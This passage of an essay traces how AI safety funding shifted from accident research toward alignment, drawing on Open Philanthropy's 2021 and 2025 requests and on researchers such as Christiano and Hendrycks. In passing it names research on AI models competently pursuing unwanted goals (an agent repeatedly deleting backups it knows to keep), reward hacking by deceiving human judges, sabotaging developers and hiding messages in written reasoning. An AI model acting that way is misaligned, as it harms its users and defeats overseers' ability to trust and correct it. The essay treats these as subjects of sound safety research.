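Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists grants totaling $16,604,737, awarded in April 2022. Open Philanthropy had earlier given the total as $15,700,072. The recipients included Roger Grosse at Toronto for interpretability, Samuel Bowman at New York University for human feedback and Michael Wellman at Michigan for measuring risks. The total was nearly six times that of the six robustness grants, although the funder also made other robustness grants.

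### What the 2025 request left out

Accidents remained part of the programme after the change of direction. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy still said it was interested in technical research that could "reduce the risk of accidents".

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) then listed adversarial machine learning first, so robustness was back at the top, at least judging by the headings. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, with typical grants of between $50,000 and $5 million. It marked eight areas as favourites, four of them in the adversarial group.

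The conditions were much narrower than in 2016. In its guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) asked for research on inputs that make a model competently pursue an undesirable goal. It excluded cases in which a model makes something up, misunderstands or gets derailed, explaining that "we expect incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers make models more capable. For example, a case would qualify if an agent knows that it must leave backups alone and keeps finding ways to delete them whenever it needs space, but not if it deletes a backup because it misread the folder's name.

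This rule excludes many accidents as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines them. The guide says that the failures found in the ToolEmu study, which introduced the simulated tool-using tasks described earlier, mostly seem like "honest mistakes". Open Philanthropy wanted follow-up work on more goal-directed failures. It also preferred cases that arise without an attacker, since it cared more about safety than security. The remaining failures are competent misbehaviour that nobody asked for, which is close to what alignment researchers mean by a problem specific to alignment.

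The funder's exclusion of incompetent failures is its clearest written use of an argument like the critics'. But the exclusion rests on a forecast that better models will make fewer mistakes, and doesn't address whether companies would pay for dedicated safety research. The forecast is also uncertain for rare mistakes, as the slow progress on self-driving cars shows.

Whether other researchers had neglected a topic did affect choices within research areas. Open Philanthropy wanted reward hacking studies to examine models that exploit the errors of human judges, and it excluded projects that only show that a learned reward model has loopholes. For tests of whether a model could sabotage its developer, it preferred settings that ordinary computer security cannot handle. It chose to study hidden messages in models' written reasoning partly because most other researchers studying whether that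 reasoning is honest had ignored them.

The 2025 request had no general rule against advancing capabilities. One suggested project would use interpretability to get a model's best performance in tests of dangerous abilities, and the funder acknowledged in the guide that a strong version could make models more capable. The funder also sought alternatives to adversarial training, partly because that method makes models less capable. It held proposals for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence to a high standard, though companies have little commercial reason to pursue such approaches.

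### Researchers who moved on

Christiano's career seems at first to fit the criticism. After the 2020 summarization project, his team at OpenAI thought the method was nearly ready for products and also began to study tasks that people could judge only with help from AI. At the start of 2021, Christiano left OpenAI to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over the team.

Christiano left after he had shown that basic RLHF worked, and he had always regarded it as a first step. He did not say that he left because companies would now do the work. In 2023 he was still enthusiastic about improving RLHF with better feedback and adversarial training, although he expected these improvements to make products more useful.

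Others were more willing to move on from ordinary RLHF. In 2022 one alignment researcher guessed that safety-minded people should not spend much more time refining it, and reported that most practitioners they had talked to agreed. As an example, the researcher cited work at OpenAI on models that criticize other models' answers, a step towards debate. The researcher also called human feedback a foundation for such methods, so people may have moved on as much because that foundation was in place as because industry was about to take over.

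Drawing on his work on Redwood Research's early attempt to make a classifier extremely reliable, Daniel Ziegler argued that later projects should choose tasks in which a model needs competence to cause a catastrophe. If a model can cause the forbidden outcome just by misunderstanding a sentence, researchers have to eliminate every misunderstanding before they can claim success, whereas if the outcome requires a deliberate plan, they can concentrate on the failures that worry them most. Open Philanthropy recommended this argument in its 2025 guide. The argument supports moving research away from everyday errors, as the critics wanted, but makes no claim about companies' incentives.

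The concern about capabilities had a more direct effect on Dan Hendrycks, who became director of the Center for AI Safety. In 2022 he and a co-author rated research areas out of three for importance, neglect and tractability, and also assessed each area's capabilities externalities. The table shows five of their judgements.

| Area | Neglect | Effect on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Making models avoid unnecessary power | 3/3 | Reduces them by default |
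| Honesty | 3/3 | Avoidable if researchers leave accuracy aside |
| Anomaly detection | 2/3 | Easy to avoid |
| Adversarial robustness | 1/3 | Almost none for images, but some text methods seem to increase them |
| Transparency | 1/3 | None so far |

Hendrycks gave adversarial robustness the lowest score for neglect but the highest for importance. He rated it so important because an AI system might one day try to maximize the score from a learned model of human values. The system could exploit any error in that model, so the model would have to withstand a very capable opponent. He also considered parts of the field neglected, such as attacks on large systems and attacks that nobody has specified in advance. He kept robustness in his programme by choosing the parts that mattered most for catastrophic risk.

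Hendrycks and his co-author set aside research on learning task-specific preferences because it makes models more capable. They hoped to recruit many mainstream researchers, and thought it would be unsafe for that many people to do work that advanced capabilities. This is the best-documented case of the criticism shaping a research programme, but Hendrycks was already working on robustness, so the concern affected which projects he recommended more than which field he worked in.

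Worry about capabilities also led MIRI to keep some of its agent foundations work secret, but that work had never been part of the accident programme.

Critch drew a different lesson and turned towards governance and problems involving many parties. Because he also criticized alignment research, its growth after 2020 cannot be explained simply as researchers and funders following his advice.

### Other explanations

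Language models may account for much of the change. When Hendrycks began his doctorate, most safety researchers were working on reinforcement learning. By the 2021 request, they could study models that wrote answers to almost any question, and projects using GPT-3 or a similar model were especially welcome under the section on human feedback. Dishonesty and persuasive wrong answers are easier to study in such a model than in an agent on a ten-by-ten grid.

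The fate of the five original problems helps to separate this explanation from the criticism.

| Problem from 2016 | In the 2021 request | In the 2025 request |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | No topic of its own | No area of its own |
| Reward hacking | One of the risks to measure | An area, limited to models that exploit human judges |
| Scalable oversight | The topic of improving human feedback | Part of tests for sabotage |
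| Safe exploration | No topic of its own | No area of its own |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Mainly competent pursuit of a wrong goal | Mainly inputs that cause competent misbehaviour |

Funders dropped side effects as a topic but kept human feedback. A shift from small reinforcement-learning agents to language models explains these choices better than an effort to avoid what industry would do anyway. If funders had mainly been avoiding such work, they should have kept side effects, since Critch expected the area to stay fairly neglected and no company appears to have used the penalties that researchers had developed. Human feedback should have been among the first topics to go, because OpenAI was already applying it to commercial models.

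The criticism better explains how the surviving topics narrowed. Work on human feedback narrowed to supervision by people who cannot judge the answer unaided, and work on reward hacking narrowed to the deception of human judges. Researchers worried about catastrophes would probably have wanted to study these harder versions anyway once the easier ones worked, so even this pattern does not show what caused the narrowing.

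New staff and new organizations also affected which research was funded. Open Philanthropy said that its 2025 list of research directions was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, and was not a list of the most important directions. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and METR did not exist in 2016, and once such groups have staff and a research agenda, they give a funder projects to support. Other funders had also appeared, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences, to whose programmes Open Philanthropy referred applicants. A funder can specialize more easily when others support the same field.

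Mainstream researchers may have taken over robustness research. This fits the low score Hendrycks gave robustness for neglectedness, and his point that one paper on adversarial robustness already had more than 10,000 citations. But a complete handover would not explain the renewed grants to Raghunathan and Xie, or the four adversarial areas among the favourites of 2025. Academic interest also differs from commercial demand, because universities may study an attack for years before any company pays for a defence.

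The evidence that the criticism caused the change is therefore weak. The criticism demonstrably affected Hendrycks's choice of projects, and at least one person at Open Philanthropy took it into account. The 2025 exclusion of incompetent failures also closely resembles the criticism. But none of these documents shows a major funder or research group dropping a line of accident research because industry would do it anyway.

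Public documents may also leave out some of the reasons. Hendrycks said he wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Critch and Krueger likewise observed that researchers tend to explain such work through its smaller, more concrete uses. A grant-maker might be just as reluctant to tell a professor that a company will soon make the proposed research unnecessary. Rejected applications, and grant-makers' notes on them, would be much better evidence of how often grant-makers turned down research for that reason.
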